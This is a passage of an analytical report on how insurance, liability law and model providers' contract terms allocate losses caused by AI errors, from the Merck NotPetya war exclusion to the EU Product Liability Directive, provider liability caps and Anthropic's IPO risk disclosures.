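The cause of a loss can also affect how much the insurer pays. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole production run of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Many policies have a separate limit for each event, so the payout can depend on whether these claims count as one event or thousands. Suppose 40 office workers each claim $100,000 for smoke inhalation, and the manager's policy pays up to $1 million per event. The insurer owes $1 million if the claims count as one event and $4 million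 if they count as 40.

Billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies should settle such questions in advance, for instance by stating whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss. To apply that rule, someone would still have to trace the hallucinations to the dataset.

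### Merck and the war exclusion

The closest precedent concerns the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017. Attackers hid malware in updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program for companies that do business in Ukraine. The malware infected about 10,000 computers at the American drug company Merck within 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its "all risks" property policies, which covered any physical loss or damage, including corrupted data, unless an exclusion applied.

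Most of the insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that the attackers very likely worked for Russia. In *Merck & Co., Inc. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled for Merck without deciding whether Kroll was right. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on an accounting-software company and its civilian customers did not qualify, whoever was behind it.

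*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, the law firm Kennedys' critique of the earlier trial ruling, argues that the judge was wrong to limit the exclusion to "traditional" warfare. Kennedys agrees, however, that the ruling was not based on a lack of attribution. The remaining insurers later settled, so nobody knows whether Kroll's evidence would have been good enough.

The appeal court restated the rule that a policyholder must show that a loss falls within the policy, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Missing logs would therefore help the building manager against an insurer that blamed the model, because the insurer could not prove that the model caused the loss. The insurer's obvious response is to make good logs a condition of cover, and a manager without them could then lose the whole claim.

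From March 2023, Lloyd's required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). Each policy also had to set out how the two sides would attribute an attack to a state. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorts the resulting clauses into seven types. The broadest excludes every state-backed attack. A narrower one keeps cover for computers outside the impaired country, unless the attack was part of a war. Both require somebody to decide whether a state was responsible.

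The model clauses handle doubt about the attacker in different ways:

- The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No 1* (2025) gives most weight to the government of the country where the affected computer is. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. PropertyCasualty360's *Lloyd's of London to exclude state backed cyber attacks from coverage* (2022) quotes a further term from the November 2021 guidance, under which the insurer pays nothing in the meantime.
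- Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) adds that if the government takes unreasonably long or never decides, the insurer has to prove attribution from other evidence.
- A later clause from the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) tells both sides to consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's statement. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* notes that some versions have no attribution process at all.

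A delay can matter as much as the final answer. The CIA and then the British government blamed Russia for NotPetya in 2018, so under the 2021 term Merck could have waited months for any payment while it replaced thousands of computers. Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers may instead pay the initial response costs and reserve the right to refuse the rest. In March 2026, they described the new exclusions as largely untested.

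An AI exclusion would be harder to apply than these clauses in one respect, because governments sometimes announce who carried out a cyberattack, but no public body routinely decides whether a model or its set-up caused a commercial loss. A policy could name an independent laboratory to decide, and state who pays until it does, but the laboratory would still need the logs.

### Can liability law fill the gap?

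Courts and lawmakers have several ways to help claimants who lack proof. The table shows how far each would help with the four kinds of failure.

| Legal rule | Unknown cause | Many systems | Unknown actor | Diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | No | Yes, once a court finds companies liable | No | No |
| Market-share liability | Only among makers of the same product | No | No | No |
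| California's AB 316 | No | Slightly | No | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the whole award from any company a court has found liable for the same harm. If the building manager and the data company are both liable for the worker's $400,000 award and the data company goes bankrupt, she can collect everything from the manager. She doesn't have to work out each company's share, but she first has to prove that they are liable.

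Market-share liability goes further. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over cancers they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and the women could not show which had made the pills their mothers took. The California Supreme Court let their claims proceed against companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

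Suppose a bankrupt deployer left no record of which AI model had caused a $400,000 injury. If liability were divided by Menlo's 2026 spending shares of 55%, 31% and 9%, the three largest providers would owe $220,000, $124,000 and $36,000. The victim would recover 95% of the loss.

Market-share liability suits AI much less well than DES, because every company's DES had the same formula, while models differ. The victim would have to show that all three models had the same defect. Tests might sometimes prove this, since different models often make the same mistakes, but a court would probably want evidence about the particular mistake. Spending is a poor measure of market share for open models, which people can download for free. The approach would not help at all in the office case, because the four companies supplied different things.

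Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state enacted this rule through AB 316 in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Air Canada had made a similar argument when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of such a defence succeeding.

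Claimants in California must still prove every part of their case, and defendants may dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. The tool company could respond to the office worker's claim by arguing that the data company had sent a false reading, but not by arguing that the agent had acted by itself.

### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), offers much more help. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, though a substantial software update can make one count as new. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, and its maker can be liable without having been careless.

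A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. If the office were in the EU, the building manager would probably be the manufacturer of its agent, and would also be liable for defective components it had chosen to connect. The worker would not have to show whether the model, the tool or the data caused the harm. In the earlier example, no single explanation had more than a 40% chance of being right, but the manager would be liable under almost all of them.

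She would still have to prove a defect, her injury and a link between them, but the directive makes each step easier:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manager to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manager does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
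3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The manager may rebut any of these presumptions. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which set out the directive's purpose, a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics or how these make causation harder to prove. The recitals also count a product's lack of legally required logging as a breach that leads to a presumed defect.

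The rule on logging matters because companies may otherwise benefit from keeping fewer records. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. Under the directive, a manufacturer that withholds evidence or omits required logging makes the claimant's case easier to prove.

A criminal's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. If a hacker had opened the vents through a security flaw in the agent, the worker could still claim in full from the manager. But the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a commercial product takes on the liability, but there may be no such business when an anonymous criminal uses the software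 directly.

The directive covers a limited range of harms. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work;
- loss of data that they do not use for work.

It would not help PocketOS recover the cost of its deleted database, or help the two million customers who each lost $10. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it, although other laws may apply.

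Two defences could matter a great deal for AI. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. AI companies may well argue this about failures that experts cannot explain, although individual EU countries can restrict the defence. The data company could argue that it supplied only information, which the recitals say is not a product. But the recitals also treat continuous traffic data for a navigation system as part of the product, and an air-quality feed looks similar.

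Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive, and EU countries cannot cap it by law. Companies can still negotiate which of them finally pays. Insurers will probably see more claims on liability policies, because manufacturers will have to pay for some unexplained accidents whose costs victims used to bear.

### Cover that does not depend on fault

First-party cover avoids the question of fault. Merck had to show that it had suffered a kind of damage its policies covered, and how much it had lost. It did not have to identify the attackers or prove that the makers of M.E.Doc had been careless. The cause mattered only because the insurers relied on an exclusion.

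The office worker's own health or disability insurer would likewise pay without asking which company was at fault. It might then take over her legal claim, as the EU directive allows, and try to recover its money. Someone would still have to prove what caused the harm, but that task would fall to a company that can afford an investigation instead of to the injured person.

Event-triggered cover, also called parametric insurance, leaves even fewer questions to settle. The insurer pays a fixed amount when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, as in some catastrophe bonds. Suppose the building manager buys a policy that pays $50,000 to any occupant who goes into hospital within a day of indoor sensors recording heavy smoke. The insurer would pay the worker whether the model, the tool, the data or a hacker caused the vents to open.

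The insurer would still need sensors that both sides trust, a clear threshold and proof of the hospital stay. The fixed payment may also be a poor match for the loss. The worker would receive $50,000 towards losses of $400,000, the same amount as somebody who spent one precautionary night in hospital. The insurer would have to pay whatever the cause, even if smoke came in through a broken window, and it would include that risk in the premium.

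This kind of cover works best for failures that are easy to measure, such as an outage at a model provider. To cover wrong answers, somebody has to keep testing the system, as Munich Re's customers do when they guarantee a level of accuracy. If the building's agent let in a little smoke every day for a year, always below the threshold, the policy would not pay, and the occupants might never learn why they were ill.

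## What do contracts between model providers and deployers shift?

Suppose the building manager in the smoke accident kept perfect records and can prove that the model misread a correct air-quality report. The manager has paid the office worker her $400,000 and wants the money back from the model provider. How much it recovers depends on their contract. Under model providers' published terms, it may recover nothing, and it will rarely recover more than it paid for the model over the past year.

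### The published terms of three providers

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive about 95% of enterprise spending on model access, so their standard terms govern much of the market. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, and still applied in late November 2026. OpenAI's Services Agreement in the table dates from May 2025. ConductAtlas reports that a newer version, dated 1 January 2026, has the same liability cap and excluded damages, and an intellectual property (IP) indemnity. Google Cloud's terms, as of April 2026, apply to its cloud services generally, not only to AI.

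| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most either side can recover | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Where that cap does not apply | Indemnities | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, unpaid fees, fraud, infringement of the other side's IP |
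| Losses neither side can recover | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits, with exceptions such as breaches of confidentiality | Indirect and consequential losses, and lost revenue, profits, savings and goodwill |
| Promise about quality | None: services and outputs come "as is" | The services match their documentation, but output may be inaccurate | None beyond what the agreement expressly states |
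| Claims the provider will pay for | Paid use of the services, or their output, infringes somebody's IP | The services or their output infringe somebody's IP | The services infringe somebody's IP, with extra protection for listed AI services |
| Claims the customer will pay for | Its inputs and data, or use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Its applications, its inputs and outputs, or use that breaks the agreement | Its applications and data, or use that breaks Google's rules |

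Consequential losses are, roughly, those that follow from the customer's own circumstances. If a provider bills a shop twice for the same requests, the overpayment is a direct loss. If an outage stops the shop from selling for a day, all three providers exclude liability for the lost profit. The deployer therefore bears most of the cost of an outage. Anthropic also accepts no liability when it suspends a customer's access, which it may do if, for example, one of its own suppliers cuts Anthropic off.

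The caps apply to both sides, but they rarely have the same amount at stake. A customer's main duty is to pay its bills, and OpenAI and Google exclude unpaid bills from the cap.

A cap based on fees also has little to do with how much harm an error could cause. A deployer that has paid $170,000 in its first month can recover at most $170,000. If it then halves its bill by switching to a cheaper model, it will in time halve its cap too, although a wrong answer would harm its customers just as much. A large cloud customer may be able to recover more, because Google's cap appears to count fees for all of its cloud platform services. A company that pays $2 million for AI and $8 million for storage and computing could then recover up to $10 million.

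Providers usually accept little or no liability for free services, unfinished products and open-weight models. Google Cloud caps its liability for free services at $5,000. It gives no indemnity for previews and other unfinished products and caps its liability for them at $25,000, with exceptions such as death or injury caused by negligence. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Open-weight models usually come with a licence in which the developer disclaims all liability. If businesses keep moving to these models, as Databricks' customers did in 2026, more of them will have no provider to claim from.

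### A $100 million error

Suppose a deployer sells accounting software and pays $2 million a year for the model behind it. The model misapplies a tax rule, the deployer's customers lose $100 million, and they recover all of it from the deployer. If the contract caps the model provider's liability at one year's fees, the deployer recovers $2 million from the provider and bears the other $98 million.

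Even the $2 million is uncertain, because the deployer first has to show that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty. Anthropic expressly declines to promise that outputs are accurate, so a wrong answer does not by itself break the contract. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, but the documentation is unlikely to guarantee correct tax advice. The provider could also argue that the money the deployer paid its customers was a consequential loss. The deployer recovers nothing if it cannot show a breach or if the provider wins this argument.

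OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* gives some customers a higher liability cap of $1 million or three times their annual payments, whichever is greater. For a clinic that pays $50,000 a year, that is 20 times its fees. The higher cap covers only liability under the addendum, which concerns protected health information.

The deployer's share of the $100 million varies widely with the promise it has obtained and the provider's finances:

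| Contract and provider | Deployer recovers | Deployer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, and the provider broke no promise or duty | $0 | $100 million |
| Standard terms, and the provider is liable | $2 million | $98 million |
| A cap of three years' fees, and the provider is liable | $6 million | $94 million |
| An uncapped indemnity for wrong answers from a solvent provider | $100 million | $0 |
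| The same indemnity from an insolvent provider that pays 10 cents on the dollar | $10 million | $90 million |

None of the three providers offers an indemnity for wrong answers in its standard terms. If one did, its value would depend on how many other deployers needed it at the same time. A provider with $500 million available for such claims could pay one deployer's $100 million loss in full. But if the same misreading cost 50 deployers $100 million each, their claims would total $5 billion and each deployer would receive $10 million. The indemnity would be worth least in the shared failures that insurers are most reluctant to cover. An insurer can run out of money too, but regulators require it to hold capital for a bad year. They set no similar requirement for a software company's indemnities.

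An insurance policy with a $50 million limit would reduce the deployer's $98 million loss to $48 million. If the deployer had only $20 million of its own, its customers would not be paid the other $28 million. If the insurer then took over the deployer's claim against the provider, the cap would still apply, so the insurer and deployer together could recover no more than $2 million.

### Copyright claims

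Providers accept large losses only for IP claims. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Anthropic began protecting customers against IP claims over generated content in late 2023, joining Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, IBM and Google, among others. If the accounting software had copied a publisher's tax guide and the publisher had won $100 million, the provider could have owed the whole amount, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Such promises are large enough that, as Sellers reports, Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities to investors.

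The protection has conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the indemnity for output does not apply if:

- the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe;
- they ignored or switched off OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features;
- somebody modified the output or combined it with products that OpenAI did not supply;
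- they had no right to use the material they put into the model;
- the claim concerns a trademark used in trade, or content from another company's service.

OpenAI's condition on modified or combined output could remove much of the protection, since nearly every deployer edits the model's output or displays it inside its own software. Anthropic's similar exception applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the change or combination. If a deployer puts a copied passage into its own font and page layout, Anthropic should still have to pay, because the new layout did not cause the infringement. OpenAI could argue that the same change ended the deployer's protection entirely. A court or arbitrator might well reject that argument, because it would leave business customers with almost no protection.

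Google's extra protection applies only to the services Google Cloud lists, which include generally available versions of Gemini. Google says customers receive the protection automatically, without amending their contracts.

An IP indemnity also covers only claims by other people. If the deployer had to withdraw its software for three months to remove the copied text, it would bear the lost sales itself.

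### Claims that come back to the deployer

Customers also indemnify providers, and the cap does not limit those indemnities either. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, for example, requires customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build. If the businesses that lost $100 million sued a provider with that term directly, the provider could lose, pay the $100 million and then demand all of it from the deployer. It might therefore bear none of the loss, whereas it could owe at most $2 million if the deployer sued it over the same mistake.

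Courts might not let the provider recover everything from the deployer. In California and many other US states, they tend to read a general indemnity narrowly when the company seeking payment was itself negligent. The deployer would still have to pay for the dispute.

Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims about the data they supply or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules, but not every claim about their applications. A deployer that followed the rules would normally owe Anthropic nothing if the model gave an ordinary wrong answer.

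The indemnity that a deployer gives Google covers claims about the deployer's applications, except to the extent that a claim arises from combining the deployer's technology with something the deployer did not supply. The deployer could argue that this exception applies because it did not supply Google's model.

Breaking a provider's rules can expose a deployer to much larger claims. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google extended its ban on "high risk activities" to AI agents. Google Cloud's April terms define these as uses where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage to property or the environment. An agent that checks structural drawings seems to meet that definition, because a missed fault can bring down a canopy. But Google's examples are nuclear facilities, air traffic control, life support and weapons, which are far more dangerous. If the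 pedestrian sued Google, the developer of the drawing tool might have to argue that its tool falls outside the definition to avoid paying for both companies.

Customers also take on much of the risk from agents. Under OpenAI's current service terms, users are responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. They must supervise the agents as closely as the task requires. A company whose agent deleted a live database, as happened at PocketOS, would therefore have a weak claim against a provider with similar terms.

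### People who never signed the contract

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. The pedestrian and the office worker never accepted a liability cap, so each can sue the deployer, the provider or both for the full loss.

The deployer can, however, cap its liability to its own customers by contract. An application developer that can recover at most $2 million from its model provider may cap its own liability to the engineering firm at $50,000. The engineering firm can't cap its liability to the pedestrian, who has signed no contract. Losses therefore tend to fall on the last company in the chain, which is often the smallest and the one that knows least about the model.

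*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how this works for a small loss. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website correctly said he could not claim it after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

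The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The customer did not need to find out who had built the chatbot, and the tribunal did not need to decide whether that company was at fault. Any claim by Air Canada to recover the money from a supplier would be a separate matter between the two businesses, and hardly worth pursuing for C$812. If 100,000 customers had relied on the same wrong answer, the airline would have owed about C$81 million, and any cap on the supplier's liability would have mattered much more.

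Anthropic requires deployers to warn users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. The tribunal saw no reason why Air Canada's customer should have had to check one part of the airline's website against another, which suggests that a warning in small print may not do much to protect deployers from such claims. But the tribunal did not base its decision on a warning of this kind, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

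The law also limits what the companies can agree between themselves. California law governs both Anthropic's and Google's terms for most US customers, and the state's Civil Code prevents a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or for intentionally injuring someone. English law prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the EU's product liability rules bar any contractual limit on what an injured person can claim.

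None of these rules helps the accounting deployer much, because its loss is financial and the misreading was probably an honest mistake. Courts usually enforce a liability cap between two businesses in that situation.

### Are these terms reasonable?

The usual economic argument for such terms is that the deployer knows what it is using the model for. A provider may charge a recipe app and a payroll company the same price per word without knowing which of them could lose millions through one wrong number. In the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for repair. The carrier did not have to pay for the profits lost while the mill stood idle, because it had no way of knowing that the mill had no spare. The rule encourages customers with a lot to lose to say so, and to pay more for better protection.

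Without a cap on liability, a provider would face adverse selection, as insurers do. Suppose it has 100 customers. Model errors cost 90 of them an average of $10,000 a year each, and the other ten $1 million each. A provider that promised full compensation and could not tell the two groups apart would have to charge every customer an extra $109,000 a year. The 90 safer customers would soon look for a cheaper provider with a cap.

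Deployers can also prevent many losses more cheaply than a provider can. The accounting company could have an accountant review unusual returns, and the building manager could require a second air-quality reading before the agent opens the vents. A provider selling to thousands of businesses cannot design such checks for each one.

Without a liability cap, a provider could also owe full damages to all its customers at once. Suppose 1,000 deployers each pay $2 million a year, and one flaw costs 50 of them $100 million each. An uncapped provider could owe $5 billion, or two and a half years of revenue. If each contract capped liability at one year's fees, the provider would owe those 50 deployers at most $100 million. Even if all 1,000 claimed the maximum, it would owe $2 billion, or one year's revenue.

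But the caps do not reduce the $5 billion loss. The 50 deployers would still bear $4.9 billion of it, partly through their insurers. An insurer that covered many of them would then face the accumulation problem that Leung and colleagues describe, so the caps would move that problem from the provider to the insurance pool.

Deployers also control the model much less than they control its use. They can test its answers, but they cannot see how the provider trained it or fix the faults they find. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from reverse engineering their services. OpenAI may also change its services during the contract. If a change makes them materially less useful, the customer's specific remedy is to end the contract, which it must decide to do within five business days of OpenAI's notice. That remedy does little for a deployer that has already relied on a faulty update.

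A cap also weakens the provider's reason to fix a fault. If the provider could have prevented the tax error for $5 million, doing so would have saved it at most $2 million in damages owed to the accounting company. It might still have spent the money to protect its reputation.

The copyright indemnities only partly fit the economic argument. Providers choose their training data, and deployers cannot check millions of documents for copyright problems, so it makes sense for providers to bear that risk. But providers also choose the training methods that affect how often a model invents facts, and they don't indemnify deployers for those errors. A likely reason is that the loss from an invented fact depends heavily on what the customer does with it. A provider can estimate its copyright exposure from its own data and filters, but knows little about the tax returns, drawings and air vents that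 depend on its model's answers.

This would be a better reason for having a cap than for giving every customer the same one. A provider could sell higher limits to customers who describe their use and accept certain checks, much as an insurer does. OpenAI's higher limit for health data is a small step in that direction.

### Who gets better terms?

Most deployers accept standard terms by clicking a button. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. Courts often read unclear wording against whoever drafted it. Anthropic wrote its terms, but they treat neither side as the drafter, so a small customer loses a rule it could otherwise have used.

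The US government has obtained better terms from OpenAI. The version of the agreement approved for federal buyers on 30 April 2026 removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the liability cap for fraud and for death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI can evidently do business without the terms it asks other customers to accept.

This is only partly evidence of bargaining power, because US law generally forbids federal agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. The cap still applies to ordinary financial losses, which may be more telling. Even the federal government can usually recover no more than it paid OpenAI over the previous 12 months.

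Smaller AI vendors seem to offer less than the large model providers. In March 2025, TermScout, a contract-data company, and Stanford's CodeX centre published a comparison of contracts, which found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33% offered an IP indemnity. 17% of the contracts included a promise that the product would match its documentation, as OpenAI's contract does. An engineering firm that buys its drawing tool from a start-up may therefore have no indemnity against copyright claims, even if the start-up has one from its own model provider.

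Liability caps are normal in software contracts, and Google applies the same cap to AI and to data storage. The high share of vendors that cap their liability is therefore not a sign that they consider AI unusually dangerous.

Published terms are also only a starting point for negotiation. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI may have obtained a much higher liability cap in a private contract, and there is no public count of how many customers have. Disputes are also hard to study because Anthropic and OpenAI send most of them to arbitration, which is usually private. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action, so 50 deployers harmed by the same flaw might have to bring 50 separate cases, each with its own experts and cap.

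Some lawmakers have tried to restrict these terms. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that small companies and start-ups should not be bound by unfair terms that suppliers of components for high-risk AI systems impose on them. The proposal would have covered terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, but it was not included in the final AI Act. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would void terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability for harm from its AI products. If a court found a cap of $2 million unreasonable under such a law, the accounting company could seek the full $100 million. It would still have to prove that the provider was liable, and it could collect only what the provider was able to pay.

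## Who bears a catastrophic loss beyond policies and contracts?

When a liability cap or a policy limit stops one company from paying, somebody else bears the rest, whether or not they agreed to. After a catastrophe that could be a deployer's shareholders, a bank that lent to it, the people it harmed or the taxpayer. It is tempting to call such a loss "unowned", but the word can mean three different things:

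- No one is legally liable. A criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to shut down a hospital network, and the police never find out who did it. If the developer broke no legal duty, the hospital has nobody to sue.
- Someone is liable but cannot pay. A court orders a start-up with $20 million to pay $100 million. The start-up is judgment-proof, meaning that it owes more than it has, so its victims lose most of their compensation.
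- Someone could pay but has made no provision for it. A model provider with $100 billion in the bank could pay a $50 billion award, but it has neither raised its prices to reflect the risk nor set any of the money aside, and it may have promised the same money to others.

### One flaw and 2,000 deployers

Suppose the misread tax rule in the earlier accounting example affects 2,000 deployers instead of one. Each pays the same provider $2 million a year, and each deployer's customers lose $100 million. The total loss is $200 billion. Trout and colleagues expect virtually no private cover for losses above $50 billion.

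Each deployer has a $25 million insurance policy and $20 million of its own. Suppose also that the deployers owe their customers the full amount, and that the provider is liable to the deployers up to the cap in its contracts.

| Who bears the loss | If the policies cover upstream failures | If the policies exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, up to one year's fees | $4 billion | $4 billion |
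| Insurers | $50 billion | $0 |
| Deployers, until their assets run out | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Customers | $106 billion | $156 billion |

Customers bear more than half of the loss even when every insurer pays in full. Assuming full payment is optimistic, because an insurer with many of these policies would receive all the claims at once. All 2,000 deployers go bankrupt in both columns, and their shareholders lose everything. Their lenders may lose less. If each deployer has a $10 million bank loan secured on its assets, the bank is repaid first, and customers lose another $20 billion in total.

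If each deployer has 10,000 customers, the average customer loses $10,000 and gets back either $4,700 or $2,200. Many businesses could survive that. The loss would be spread over 20 million customers, much as insurance would do, but those with the least savings would suffer most.

The result changes again if the deployers have capped what they owe their own customers. With a cap of $10 million each, they would owe only $20 billion in all. Their insurance would pay it and they would all survive. Customers would bear the other $180 billion because no one would owe it to them, whereas in the table they go unpaid because the deployers run out of money.

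### Can the victims collect from the provider?

The unpaid customers never agreed to the provider's cap, so they might sue the provider directly. They would probably lose if the harm came from a tax error, because US courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses in negligence from a company they have no contract with. States make different exceptions to this principle, called the economic loss rule. Unless an exception applied, the provider might owe nothing beyond its $4 billion, however much cash it had.

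The rule would not protect the provider if the same flaw caused $200 billion of injuries and damage to strangers' property, for instance by making AI agents open the wrong valves at thousands of factories. If a court found the provider fully liable, the provider could have to pay the missing $106 billion as well as the $4 billion. It might demand the money back from deployers under their indemnities, but the deployers would have nothing left.

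Some providers could pay $110 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a profit of about $132 billion for 2025. But most enterprise spending on models goes to Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend mainly on money from investors.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's 2026 share-offering filing says the company's current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company also warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks insurers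 may also lack the expertise.

Companies have a legal reason to include such warnings, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk that the company disclosed. Anthropic has made heavy use of this protection. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurers' capacity, because it agrees with the $50 billion threshold from Trout and colleagues. Some of them work for a company that sells AI insurance and would gain from a higher figure.

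In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers harms only where they might cost Anthropic money. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. The omission is normal because a prospectus is meant to inform investors, but other people most need to know about the harms that nobody could make Anthropic pay for.

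Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This duty gives victims no claim on the company's money, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over its downloading of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). The settlement exceeded the company's insurance, and Semafor, summarising a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic would pay some of it from its own funds.

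The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum was about $75 billion. Anthropic had raised $32 billion by then, and its lawyers had told the court that the damages might threaten the business. An award near the maximum would have bankrupted the company and left the authors to share what remained, so they had good reason to accept much less.

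Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. The filing also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing convertible notes that had risen in value, and little of it was cash leaving the company. The planned share sale would raise another $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, at the price range in the November amendment.

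So $131 billion would cover the $110 billion in the factory example if Anthropic owed nothing to anyone else. But it has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). AdValorem, an investment firm, says in *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. About $213.8 billion of the total comes from deals that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions being met before they start.

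In normal times Anthropic would pay much of this from its revenue, which reached $17 billion in the third quarter, though it still made an operating loss of $567 million. After a catastrophe, customers might leave while Anthropic still had to pay for computing power.

In bankruptcy, the victims would compete with suppliers for the company's assets. Suppose Anthropic has $131 billion, victims are owed $110 billion, and suppliers are owed $200 billion for broken contracts. The $200 billion is only illustrative, since suppliers could reduce their losses by renting much of the capacity to others. If all these creditors rank equally, each receives about 42 cents on the dollar, so the victims get about $46 billion and lose the other $64 billion.

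### Paying claims with investors' money

A company self-insures when it bears its own losses, whether by choice or because nobody will insure it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. It put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. According to Semafor, OpenAI had raised $60 billion by then, at least 200 times the value of that cover.

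OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had insurance and was looking at different structures, but did not have a captive.

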